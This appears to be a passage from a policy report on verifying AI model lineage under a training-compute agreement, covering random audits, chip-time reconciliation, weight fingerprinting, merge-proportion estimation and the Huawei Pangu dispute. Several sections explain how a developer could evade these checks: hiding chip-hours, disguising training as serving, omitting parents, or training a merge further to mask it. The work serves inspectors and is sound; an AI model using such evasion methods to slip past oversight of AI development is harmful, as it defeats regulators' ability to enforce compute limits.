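Users could examine a public file in Rakuten's case and a service's logs in Cursor's. Outsiders would have no such clue to the parent of a model that a company used only internally. Both companies were also promoting their models as their own work, which gave them reasons unrelated to training limits to omit the parent. An authority should therefore expect some omissions even from developers who are well below the limit.

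### Random audits

An authority that cannot check every declaration can check a random sample. If a fraction *d* of declarations is defective and inspectors check *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one defect is

P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 2 per cent of declarations are defective and an authority checks 150 at random, the probability of missing every defect is 0.98^150, or 4.8 per cent, so the probability of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. The authority would need roughly the same number of checks for 5,000 declarations as for 50,000, because the size of the registry hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample.

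Each check has to look for what is missing from the declaration as well as verify what is in it. For a training run, the inspector checks the records for which files the software loaded and compares their hashes with that of the declared seed checkpoint. For a merge, the inspector repeats the calculation, and the hash will not match if a branch is missing. To find gaps further up the lineage, the inspector has to trace the parents of each sampled model back to a root, so a single check may involve six links and several companies.

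The formula holds only if a check always finds a defect when there is one. If inspectors notice only half the defects they encounter, the effective rate is 1 per cent, and 150 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 300 checks.

A clean result also gives only limited assurance. After 150 random checks without a defect, the authority can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 per cent of declarations are defective, but in a registry of 10,000 that could still mean nearly 200 defective declarations. If only one of the 10,000 conceals an illegal merge, the checks have a 1.5 per cent chance of selecting it. Random audits are good at measuring carelessness and deterring developers who would have to lie often, but they are unlikely to catch a single, carefully chosen lie.

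The authority could improve the odds by checking every model above, say, half the limit and randomly sampling the rest. The random sample is necessary because a developer can move a model below that threshold by omitting enough of its parents. But sampling the registry cannot find a model that nobody declared.

### Matching chip time to declared models

Inspectors can look for undeclared models through compute reconciliation, which uses the same register of chip use as compute accounting. Every large block of chip time at a declared site must match a declared model or some other declared use. Baker and colleagues treat this as separate from checking the declared models themselves. It resembles the way nuclear inspectors balance the material entering and leaving a plant.

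Suppose the developer in the three-branch example has 10,000 H100 chips and inspectors examine a 90-day period. The developer must account for 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, a chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Seed checkpoint | 1.4 |
| Branches A, B and C, at 2.8 each | 8.4 |
| Answering users' requests | 9.8 |
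| Idle or under repair | 2.0 |
| Total | 21.6 |

If the developer doesn't declare branch C, 2.8 million chip-hours are unexplained. That is 13 per cent of the total, or nearly 12 days of computing at the whole site, so the developer has to account for that time some other way.

One way for a developer to account for the missing hours is to exaggerate how slowly the other runs went. Here, the developer would have to claim that the seed checkpoint and branches A and B reached only 29 per cent of maximum speed. Inspectors could test the claim by rerunning part of a declared run. Baker and colleagues also propose installing power meters and other sensors, and comparing the readings with what the declared work should produce. But they say researchers still have to work out how to predict a workload's best achievable speed and power use.

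If inspectors can account for chip time only to within 10 per cent, about 2.2 million chip-hours could go unexplained every 90 days. That is enough for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. With an error of 1 per cent, a developer could still hide 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer could also disguise training as serving customers. In reinforcement learning, some chips update the weights while others run the model to produce attempts at tasks. Cursor used separate groups of machines for these two jobs when it trained Composer 2. The machines that produce attempts do much the same work as machines that answer users, so inspectors would need to see where the outputs went.

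Even perfect reconciliation would not catch most false parent declarations. The hours for branch A match a declared model whether its developer names the right seed checkpoint, the wrong one or none. A developer could also bring in weights from another company, or weights trained before the agreement, and the site's records would not show the earlier training. The merge would be too short to notice. But reconciliation could force the developer to declare all three branches, so inspectors would at least know which models the developer could merge.

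The calculation leaves out chips at undeclared sites, just as the IAEA's left out Iraq's undeclared facilities. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task. They suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, with satellite images as a supplement. States could start these with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They would therefore probably work better for finding a hidden data centre, which takes many people to build and run, than for detecting a merge, which an engineer who has all three branches can do alone.

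## Comparing a model's weights with those of its declared parent

If a developer declares that branch A of the three-branch example started from a certain seed checkpoint, an inspector who has the weights of both can test the claim by comparing them. A model's weights keep traces of its starting weights, often even after a great deal of further training. The test doesn't rely on data-centre records, so it can catch a falsely declared parent that compute reconciliation would miss.

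### Why descent leaves traces

An enormous number of different weight settings give a network the same behaviour. A training run's random starting weights largely determine which of these settings it approaches, so two independent runs end with very different weights even if they use the same design and data. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well, so the errors are small, the corrections are small, and the final weights are usually close to the starting ones.

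How close a fine-tuned model stays to its parent depends on the training method. The image models that Falk and colleagues fine-tuned ended up, on average, about an eighth as far from their parents as separately trained models were from each other, but this average combines two very different groups. Models trained with plain gradient descent moved only 3.2 units, while those trained with AdamW, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, moved 448. The larger distance is almost a quarter of the length of the full weight vector, but still only a sixth of the distance between independent models.

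Long training moves a model's weights further from its parent's, but traces of the parent remain. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) offers an explanation. Training changes weights in directions that reduce the error. Moving from one weight setting to an equivalent one leaves the error the same, so training does not move the weights in that direction, and the model keeps the arbitrary part of its starting arrangement. This argument is exact only for idealized training, and AdamW does not fully meet its conditions, but the paper reports very strong matches even for models trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

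### Cosine similarity

The simplest comparison treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and measures whether the two lists point in the same direction. For lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

It is 1 if the lists are identical or differ only in scale, and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Here are three invented models with four weights each:

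| Model | Weights | Cosine with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2, −1, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.1, −0.9, 2.9, 1.2 | 0.998 |
| Independent model | −1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.08 |

For the independent model, the products are −2, −2, 3 and 2, which add up to 1. Dividing by √15 × √10 gives 0.08. With only four weights, an unrelated model could easily score much higher by chance. For random lists of *n* numbers, the score is typically about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.0014 for half a million weights.

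Real models come fairly close to this. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of the language model Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Other independent pairs score higher. *Training Leaves Traces* found 0.09 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA and 0.16 between Llama 3 and Mistral, so trained networks with similar designs evidently share some structure.

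*Training Leaves Traces* therefore removes a pattern that all such networks share before comparing them. It multiplies the successive weight tables within each block of the network, subtracts the part of the product that also appears in independently trained models, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' remainders. On small GPT-2 models, this cut the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Compared with Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tune by outside researchers, scored 0.996. Seven independently trained models with the same layout all scored below 0.001.

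CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code, scored only 0.336, though that is still hundreds of times higher than any independent model's score. CodeLlama is a better guide to the three-branch example than the chat model is, because each branch uses twice as much training compute as the seed checkpoint. An inspector should therefore expect a modest score even if the declaration is true.

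### Layer spread and singular values

An inspector can compare statistics for each layer instead of individual weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention tables. This gives four sequences per model, with one value per layer, and the method correlates each sequence with the matching one from the other model. If the standard deviations for one table across four layers are 0.020, 0.026, 0.023 and 0.031 in the parent and 0.021, 0.027, 0.024 and 0.032 in the child, the correlation is exactly 1, because each of the child's values is 0.001 higher.

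This method can compare models with different numbers of layers by stretching the shorter sequence. Yoon and colleagues found nearly identical curves for Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's fine-tuned version of it. They also found strong similarities between a small Qwen model and a mixture-of-experts model built from it. They do not guarantee that the method works for models with fewer than a billion weights.

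The weakness is that each sequence contains only a few dozen numbers. The curves of two unrelated models will correlate somewhat if the spread rises with depth in both.

A table of weights can also be summarised by its singular values, which measure how much it stretches different inputs. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of language models this way. For each table in each layer, they squared the singular values, added them up and took the square root, then correlated the two models' results across layers. Pairs with a common base scored close to 1. Pairs from one series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored lower, and pairs of independent origin scored lowest.

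When a table's weights average about zero, as they usually do, this total is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant. The measure is therefore closely related to layer spread. It probably separates the groups better because it also covers the feed-forward tables, which process each token separately. In the same tests, the attention-only method of Yoon and colleagues gave overlapping scores for independent pairs and same-series pairs. Models in a series share a training recipe but not necessarily weights, so a high layer-spread score can reflect similar training instead of descent.

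Chen and colleagues also compare the directions in which each table stretches its inputs, which are more sensitive to later training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a copy fine-tuned on a tenth of a public dataset and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it. Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184 against its official "Thinking" version. Chen and colleagues do not convert these scores into FLOP, but an inspector could use them to question a developer who described heavy retraining as a light adjustment.

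| Signal | Later training it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity | Fine-tuning, merged adapters, quantization; weaker after long continued training | Needs tables of the same shape |
| Layer spread | Fine-tuning, continued pre-training, conversion to a mixture of experts | Some models without common weights also score high |
| Singular values | Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (setting weights to zero), merging | Totals barely distinguish models with a common base |

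Results also depend on which unrelated pairs a test includes. On the public benchmark LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein set each method to allow false matches in 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. Layer spread identified 99.2 per cent of the related pairs, although Chen and colleagues had found it unreliable on their own harder selection of pairs. HuRef, a fingerprint based on attention weights, identified 94.3 per cent. Zhang and Goldstein's method, which compares the tables that turn tokens into numbers, identified all the related pairs.

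### Results from modelDNA

An inspector would do best to use several signals. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines four: direct similarity, layer spread, singular values, and the short lists of scaling factors and offsets that a network applies between its larger tables. The tool reads only 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large table, at positions that are the same for every model of that shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the complete model.

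A developer might agree more readily to a test that reads at most 2 per cent of a secret model than to one that needs the whole file. Inspectors can also use the sampled weights to estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model.

A statistical formula turns the four signals into a probability of descent. If the tool cannot calculate a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, which moves the result towards that of an unrelated pair instead of treating the missing signal as evidence. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent.

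The test of 15 published models took the true parents from the makers' documentation rather than from Hugging Face's `base_model` field, because the tool is meant to check that field. The models included chat versions, models with continued pre-training and a descendant of a merged model. In the 13 scored cases, the tool ranked the true parent first and gave it a probability of at least 0.94.

The 107 unrelated pairs, all from different model families, produced no false positives. The highest score was 0.66, in the range where the tool gives no firm verdict.

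Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the right family out of their test, such as Mistral 7B version 0.3 for a model made from version 0.1, because those models are related. That is fair when testing ancestry, but an agreement often needs the exact version. If the two best candidates are from the same family and their probabilities differ by no more than 0.03, the tool reports a tie. An inspector would then need a hash or the training records to tell the two candidates apart.

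The remaining two models were deliberately difficult. One had 48 layers where its parent had 32, and the tool reported no match and noted the difference in depth. The other was a copy in a packed 4-bit format that the tool cannot read fully. The tool ranked its true parent first but gave no verdict. The tool also identified the right parent for one very light fine-tune, but described the model as a quantized copy because its cosine with the parent was 0.9998. An inspector who relied on that label would have missed that the developer had trained the model.

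### How many false matches to expect

By the usual 95 per cent standard, zero errors in 107 comparisons rules out a false-match rate above about 2.8 per cent, but not a lower one. This follows from the same formula used for random audits. If the true rate were 2.8 per cent, the chance of seeing no false matches in 107 independent comparisons would be just under 5 per cent.

A low rate can still produce many false matches in a large registry:

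| Unrelated pairs compared | False matches at 2.8% | False matches at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 280 | 10 |
| 12.5 million (all pairs among 5,000 models) | 350,000 | 12,500 |

Suppose inspectors test 10,000 pairs of models, and in 50 of them one model is the undeclared parent of the other. If they find all 50 and the false-match rate is 2.8 per cent, they get about 330 matches, of which only 15 per cent are right.

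No unrelated pair in the test came near the reporting threshold, so the true rate may be far below the 2.8 per cent bound. But that bound is optimistic, because the 107 comparisons reuse the same small group of models and so contain less information than 107 independent ones.

*Training Leaves Traces* calls a model related to a reference model if the pair scores higher than the reference model does with each of *n* independently trained models. An unrelated model has at most a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of passing this test. With the seven independent models available for Llama 2, that limit is one in eight, however large the gap in scores. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take 99 independently trained models of the same layout, and developers are unlikely to have published that many for any large design. Adding more descendants of the same few root models would not lower the limit.

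Zhang and Goldstein instead calculate how likely two unrelated models would be to match as closely as the tested pair by chance. This can give extremely small probabilities without a large reference collection, but the probabilities are valid only as far as the mathematical assumptions hold. They also count two models that started from the same random weights as related, which would be a false match under the narrow definition of a parent.

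Checking a declaration is easier than searching for undeclared parents, because it takes only one comparison per declared link. The greater danger in checking is that the test misses a real parent and an honest developer comes under suspicion. A test that found 13 parents out of 13 could still have a true success rate as low as 79 per cent, since a test with that rate would find all 13 about 5 per cent of the time (0.79^13). A declared parent that does not match, or an undeclared one that does, should therefore lead to a request for training records before anyone alleges a breach.

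### Which of two models came first

Most of these measures give the same score whichever model comes first, so they would not expose a developer who declared the child as the parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to recover the direction of descent as well, using weights alone, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*.

The method first measures the distances between all the models and groups close ones into families. Within each family, a model is usually closer to its parent than to its grandparent or siblings. For models made with adapters, the distance is the rank of the difference between two models' weights. An adapter built from tables 8 numbers wide changes the parent's weights by a rank of at most 8, while two siblings made with such adapters can differ by a rank of up to 16.

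To find the direction, the method measures kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie far from the rest:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here *w* is a weight and μ is the average weight. If half of a table's weights are −1 and half are 1, the kurtosis is 1. If a table contains −3, 3 and six zeros, the kurtosis is 20.25 / 2.25², or 4. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis usually rises during broad pre-training and falls during specialized fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned models, the one with the highest kurtosis is therefore probably the oldest. An algorithm then chooses the set of arrows that links the whole family at the lowest total distance, with a penalty for arrows that contradict the order suggested by kurtosis.

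They tested this on image models they had fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if both its place and direction were right.

| Collection | Correct links |
|---|---|
| 105 models, adapters of different ranks | 100% |
| 105 models, adapters of one rank | 96% |
| 105 models, full fine-tuning | 94% |
| 105 models, both kinds of training | 83% |
| 121 models in one five-level family | 79% |

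The method correctly identified all but one of the links among five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It classified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, although the two are siblings.

To use the method, an inspector must know whether each model came from broad training or from specialization, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two cases. Horwitz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume this is known for public models. That assumption is less reasonable for an agreement with a lower cap on post-training, where the stage of training is one of the facts in dispute. An inspector who relied on the developer's claim about the stage could mistake the child model for the parent.

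Falk and colleagues got much worse results when they tried the method on their own image models. Each test had ten pre-trained models and twelve descendants of each, for 120 true links. The method found most of the links when the descendants were successive checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, but almost none when they came from separate runs that differed in some setting.

| What differed between the descendants | Accuracy | F1 score | Equivalent correct links out of 120 |
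|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | 0.997 | 0.82 | 98 |
| Random seed | 0.987 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Learning rate (size of training steps) | 0.987 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Final layers | 0.987 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Optimizer (rule for updating weights) | 0.986 | 0.00 | 0 |

Accuracy looks high throughout because it also counts the thousands of pairs that have no link. Someone who labelled all 130 models unrelated would score 0.993, better than the method did in four of the five tests. The F1 score reveals the method's failure because it combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true.

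The families were still far apart, but it was hard to tell which model descended from which within a family of very similar models. In the three-branch example, an inspector could probably confirm that branches A, B and C belong to the family of the declared seed checkpoint. Distance and kurtosis might not show which checkpoint in that family the branches started from.

### Tests that do not need the weights

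Some developers will refuse to hand over weights, even to a secure facility, but might let inspectors query the model. Several methods use a model's behaviour, but some of these also need its weights. The method in *Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024), for example, needs the weights of both models. It estimates how the difference in weights would change a candidate parent's outputs, then compares the estimate with the child's real outputs. In one demonstration, it correctly traced parents, grandparents and great-grandparents among 300 networks.

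*PhyloLM* (2024) uses only generated text. It measures how similar the models' answers are, turns the similarities into distances and draws a family tree, much as biologists do with genes. The tree has no root or arrows and places every model at the tip of a branch, so it can show an inspector that two models appear closely related but not whether one is the other's parent.

Similar answers are also weak evidence of shared weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origins gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Unusual knowledge is stronger evidence. In one case they describe, investigators linked a model called Llama3-V to the MiniCPM family by asking it to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. Even then, a model trained on another's answers could pick up some of the same knowledge without inheriting any weights.

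*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) recovers the direction of descent without looking at weights. The method gives each model a fixed text and records the probability the model assigns to each successive token. The average logarithm of these probabilities, called the log-likelihood, measures how well the model predicts the text. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's examples, and a child inherits much of the increase from its parent.

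The true parent should therefore differ from its child on one task only, the one used in the last round of fine-tuning. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a root model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. These are invented changes in log-likelihood between the final model and two candidate parents:

| Candidate parent | Change on mathematics | Change on translation | Score |
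|---|---|---|---|
| Root model | +0.7 | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics model | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.4 |

The score is the largest increase minus either the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. The root model scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the mathematics model scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the mathematics model, which is the correct parent, scores higher. The researchers calculate this score for every ordered pair and choose the tree with the highest total.

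They tried the method on 25 trees of seven or nine language models each. With examples from the training data, it identified 74 per cent of parents correctly, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing in a seven-model tree. A simpler comparison of outputs, which needed the root to be specified in advance, identified 62 per cent. With new examples of the same tasks, the figures fell to 56 and 51 per cent. Simple distances between the models' weights, by contrast, recovered every link in every tree, but did not show which of the two linked models was the parent.

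The method also requires the inspector to know all the fine-tuning tasks and have access to every model in the tree, and it does not cover merges. A developer might supply the training data, because Scher and colleagues already ask for it before large runs in their draft agreement. But no inspector can be sure of having every intermediate model, since the inspection is partly meant to find missing ones. At 74 per cent, the test could help inspectors choose which declarations to examine more closely but could not replace access to the weights.

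### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In 2025 a single similarity score led to a public accusation that remained unresolved. On 30 June the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, arguing that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and then trained it further.

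Their main evidence was layer spread. The two models' curves correlated at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four attention tables, an average of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found very similar curves in the feed-forward tables.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not based the model on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had developed it independently on Huawei's Ascend chips.

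Critics also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights. A former employee claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news.

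The score of 0.927 was unusual, but the comparison group was small. Pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, so some models that Alibaba had trained separately scored nearly as high. Chen and colleagues later found that this statistic gives overlapping results for independent and same-series models, which weakens the evidence further. Yoon and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of individual weights, which would have been stronger evidence.

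They also cited the case as proof that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount in Huawei's technical report. This is proof only if Huawei started from Qwen. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the score is a false match.

The paper's main author claimed to be a Korean student at a university in Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. The evidence justified investigating Pangu's origin but was not enough to establish it. Under an agreement, inspectors could have asked Huawei for early checkpoints and training records, and compared the two sets of weights with more than one method.

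### What weight comparisons miss

Distillation leaves no link between the student's weights and the teacher's. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distilled students agreed with their teachers more often than before distillation, but their lineage score was about 0.002, no higher than that of unrelated models. Comparing weights can therefore support a developer's claim that a teacher was not a parent in the narrow sense, but it cannot show whether the developer used a teacher.

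Changes to a model's shape also make comparison harder, as the 48-layer model showed. Layer spread can still give a score after such a change, but it is the signal most likely to make a similarly trained model look like a descendant. If a developer declares that it changed the number of layers, inspectors can ask which original layer each new one came from and compare each pair.

A developer determined to hide a model's parent can weaken the traces, so a low score does not prove that the model is independent.

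All the weight-based tests also need a candidate parent to compare with. If a company started from a private checkpoint it never registered, inspectors may find that the new model matches nothing they hold, the same result they would get for a true root model.

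## Working out the parents and proportions of a merged model

A merged model has several parents, so a test that picks only the best candidate gives an incomplete answer. The parents also tend to look alike, because they normally share a base. Merging models with different bases takes an extra step to match up their internal units, as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *AttnDiff* (2026), a study of ways to recognise models, compared one merge with its three parents and got cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. Those scores place the merge in the right family, but they don't show how much each parent contributed.

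The compute count doesn't depend on the proportions, but they are useful as a check. If the proportions estimated from the weights match those the developer declared, the declared parents are probably right. If they don't match, a parent may be missing from the declaration.

### A merge as a weighted sum

In the simplest kind of merge, every weight is a weighted sum of the parents' weights at the same position:

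y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here y is the list of the merged model's weights, x₁ and x₂ are the parents' lists, and the αs are the proportions. The modelDNA tool reads the same positions from every model of a given shape, so the formula also holds for the sampled weights. Bin Adil and Aamir can therefore estimate the proportions from about 500,000 of them.

Most other merge methods come close to this form. Task arithmetic adds scaled-down changes from several fine-tuned models to their common base. With scales of 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.5 of the first model, 0.3 of the second and 0.2 of the base. Spherical interpolation is almost the same as plain averaging when the parents are similar, as they usually are. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, discard some of each parent's changes, so the formula no longer holds for individual weights but is roughly right on average.

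### Why the proportions must sum to one

Least squares, the standard way to fit such a formula, chooses the proportions that minimise the total squared difference between the merge and the weighted sum. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, it produces noise if it may choose any numbers at all, because the candidates are nearly parallel. This invented example has four weights per model:

| Model | Weights | Difference from the base |
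|---|---|---|
| Base | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Parent P | 11, 11, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Parent Q | 10, 10, 11, 11 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Merge of 70% P and 30% Q | 10.7, 10.7, 10.3, 10.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 |

Suppose a base model has two weights, (10, 10), and models P and Q have weights (11, 10) and (10, 11). P and Q have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Adding 0.7 of P to 0.3 of Q gives a merge with weights (10.7, 10.3), but so does adding 0.4 of P to 0.63 of the base, without Q. An inspector could not tell from this fit whether Q was a parent. In real models the wrong combinations don't match exactly, but they can come close enough that small errors make one of them fit best.

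The wrong combination adds up to 1.03, so requiring a total of 1 rules it out. With that requirement, the inspector can subtract the base, x₀, from everything:

y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

The base's share is whatever is left over. In the example, 0.7 and 0.3 are now the only solution, which leaves zero for the base. The fit works because it compares only what each parent changed, and separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Small errors change the shares only slightly. If the merge's first weight were 10.8 instead of 10.7, the shares would be 0.75 for P, 0.30 for Q and −0.05 for the base.

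Parents can still be too similar, for instance if a developer fine-tuned one from the other. If two parents' changes have a correlation above 0.95, the tool warns that it cannot reliably estimate how much each contributed.

### Three tests on published models

Bin Adil and Aamir tried the method on three models with 7 billion weights and a documented history.

| Model | Published history | Recovered shares | Verdict |
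|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe | Two parents, proportions varying by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | Merge |
| Monarch | Three parents: 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch | Further training of a merge | 1.000 for Monarch, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

NeuralPipe's recipe uses the same layer-by-layer values as the Spheron example. When the tool fitted each layer separately, it recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a largest error of 0.048. For the feed-forward tables, the correlation was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and no method could determine which one a weight came from.

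The overall figure is 0.644 even though both published curves average 0.5, probably because least squares gives more influence to the places where the parents differ most. An inspector should therefore compare a declared recipe with the fit for each layer, not with the overall figure. Merges like those in *Darwin Family* (2026) need an even finer comparison because they use a separate ratio for every table of weights.

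For Monarch, the tool estimated every share to within 0.011 of the published figure but did not classify the model as a merge. Two of the three parents differed from the base in nearly the same way (correlation 0.987). The recipe also uses DARE, which randomly discards some of each parent's changes and scales up the rest. This added noise about as large as the changes themselves.

An inspector could check how Monarch was made by repeating the merge and comparing the hash of the result with Monarch's. The recipe in the model card, mlabonne's *Monarch-7B*, gives the proportions, the fraction of changes kept from each parent (0.65, 0.6 and 0.6) and the random seed (0). With a different seed, the software would discard different changes and the hash would not match. A lineage declaration for this kind of merge therefore has to include the seed.

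A fitted share of 1.000 does not prove that no model is missing between an ancestor and its descendant. The fit gave Monarch the whole share of AlphaMonarch, and Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch its immediate ancestor. However, the model card, mlabonne's *AlphaMonarch-7B*, names NeuralMonarch-7B as the model that mlabonne trained further, and lists Monarch's three parents as the models in the underlying merge. Monarch thus appears to be at least a grandparent, and the training in between was too light to change the fitted share.

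### The threshold for calling a model a merge

High similarity between a model and the best-fitting mixture proves little, because any mixture from the right family looks similar. Bin Adil and Aamir instead measure how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate:

gain = 1 − (mismatch of the best mixture) / (mismatch of the best single candidate)

An exact merge scores close to 1. NeuralPipe scored 0.78 and Monarch 0.219. The tool classifies a model as a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

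The threshold keeps siblings, models that share a base with the candidates but do not descend from a merge of them, from being mistaken for merges. A sibling typically scores about 0.25, because a second candidate always improves the fit a little by chance. Geometry gives the same figure if the mismatch is a squared distance. Suppose three developers fine-tune one base equally strongly in unrelated directions, so that their changes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from the third model to either of the others is 1 + 1 = 2, and to the midpoint between them it is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. Using both candidates therefore reduces the mismatch by 25 per cent, although the third model contains nothing from either.

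Monarch, a real merge, scored lower than some sibling models, which had only been fine-tuned from the same public model. Any threshold low enough to count Monarch as a merge would also count those siblings, and their developers would have to answer for merges they never made.

A second prototype, *Stemma*, is also designed to risk missing a parent rather than name a false one. On four merges built for the test, it named no false parents and found 79 per cent of the true ones on average. Its average error in the proportions was 0.0004 for a DARE merge and 0.027 for spherical interpolation, but 0.126 for two TIES merges. Four merges are too few to establish error rates.

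*Stemma* also reports a merge that was closer to the root model than either of its parents. Averaging partly cancels the parents' separate changes, which moves the result back towards their common origin. An inspector who assumed that models nearer the root are older would place this merge before its parents.

### What happens when a parent is missing from the list

The method can only divide a model among the candidates the inspector supplies. While developing the tool, Bin Adil and Aamir ran it on AlphaMonarch with some of its more distant ancestors but without Monarch. The fit gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The shares looked like merge proportions but didn't reflect how the model was made, and the gain was too low for the tool to classify it as a merge.

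In the three-branch example, a developer could exploit this by averaging all three branches but declaring a half-and-half merge of A and B. We assume that each branch changed the seed checkpoint equally strongly and in a direction unrelated to the others.

| Candidates in the fit | Recovered shares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.75 |
| A, B and the seed checkpoint | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
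| A, B, C and the seed checkpoint | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1 |

An inspector who fits only the declared parents recovers exactly the false proportions, with a gain far above the threshold. Adding the seed checkpoint to the fit exposes the problem, because branch C's share goes to the checkpoint that C started from. A developer could anticipate this and declare an equal merge of A, B and the seed checkpoint. The fitted proportions would then match the declared ones, and the only remaining clue would be an imperfect fit, which an exact merge should not produce.

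Inspectors should therefore always include the shared base and treat any leftover mismatch as a reason to repeat the merge. They can also add every registered model from the same family to the list. This would expose branch C if the developer had registered it as a model and left it out of the merge's parents, but not if C had no entry.

Finding an undeclared merge is harder than checking a declared one. The modelDNA tool's ordinary scan suggests a merge only if a model matches candidates from two different families. Most merges, including AlphaMonarch, stay within one family, and the scan reported only a family match for AlphaMonarch. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests many candidates together and returns an empty set if none of them appears to be a parent. An empty set would alert inspectors to a gap in the registry, but they would still have to find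 the missing model.

### Further training after the merge

Developers often train a merged model further, which moves it away from the exact weighted sum. Bin Adil and Aamir put the gain for a merge with subsequent fine-tuning at about 0.4, not far above the threshold.

The farther a merge is from its nearest parent, the more training it takes to hide the merge. In the four-weight example, the squared distance from the merge to P is 0.36. If further training adds a squared distance *s* in a direction unrelated to either parent, the gain becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + *s*). The gain is 0.40 at *s* = 0.54 and falls to the threshold of 0.30 at *s* = 0.84, when training has moved the weights about one and a half times as far as the merge was from P.

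A merge made mostly from one parent is much easier to hide. With 95 per cent P and 5 per cent Q, the squared distance to P is 0.01, and an *s* of about 0.023 is enough to hide the merge. Yet the compute rule counts all of Q's training, however small Q's share of the merge.

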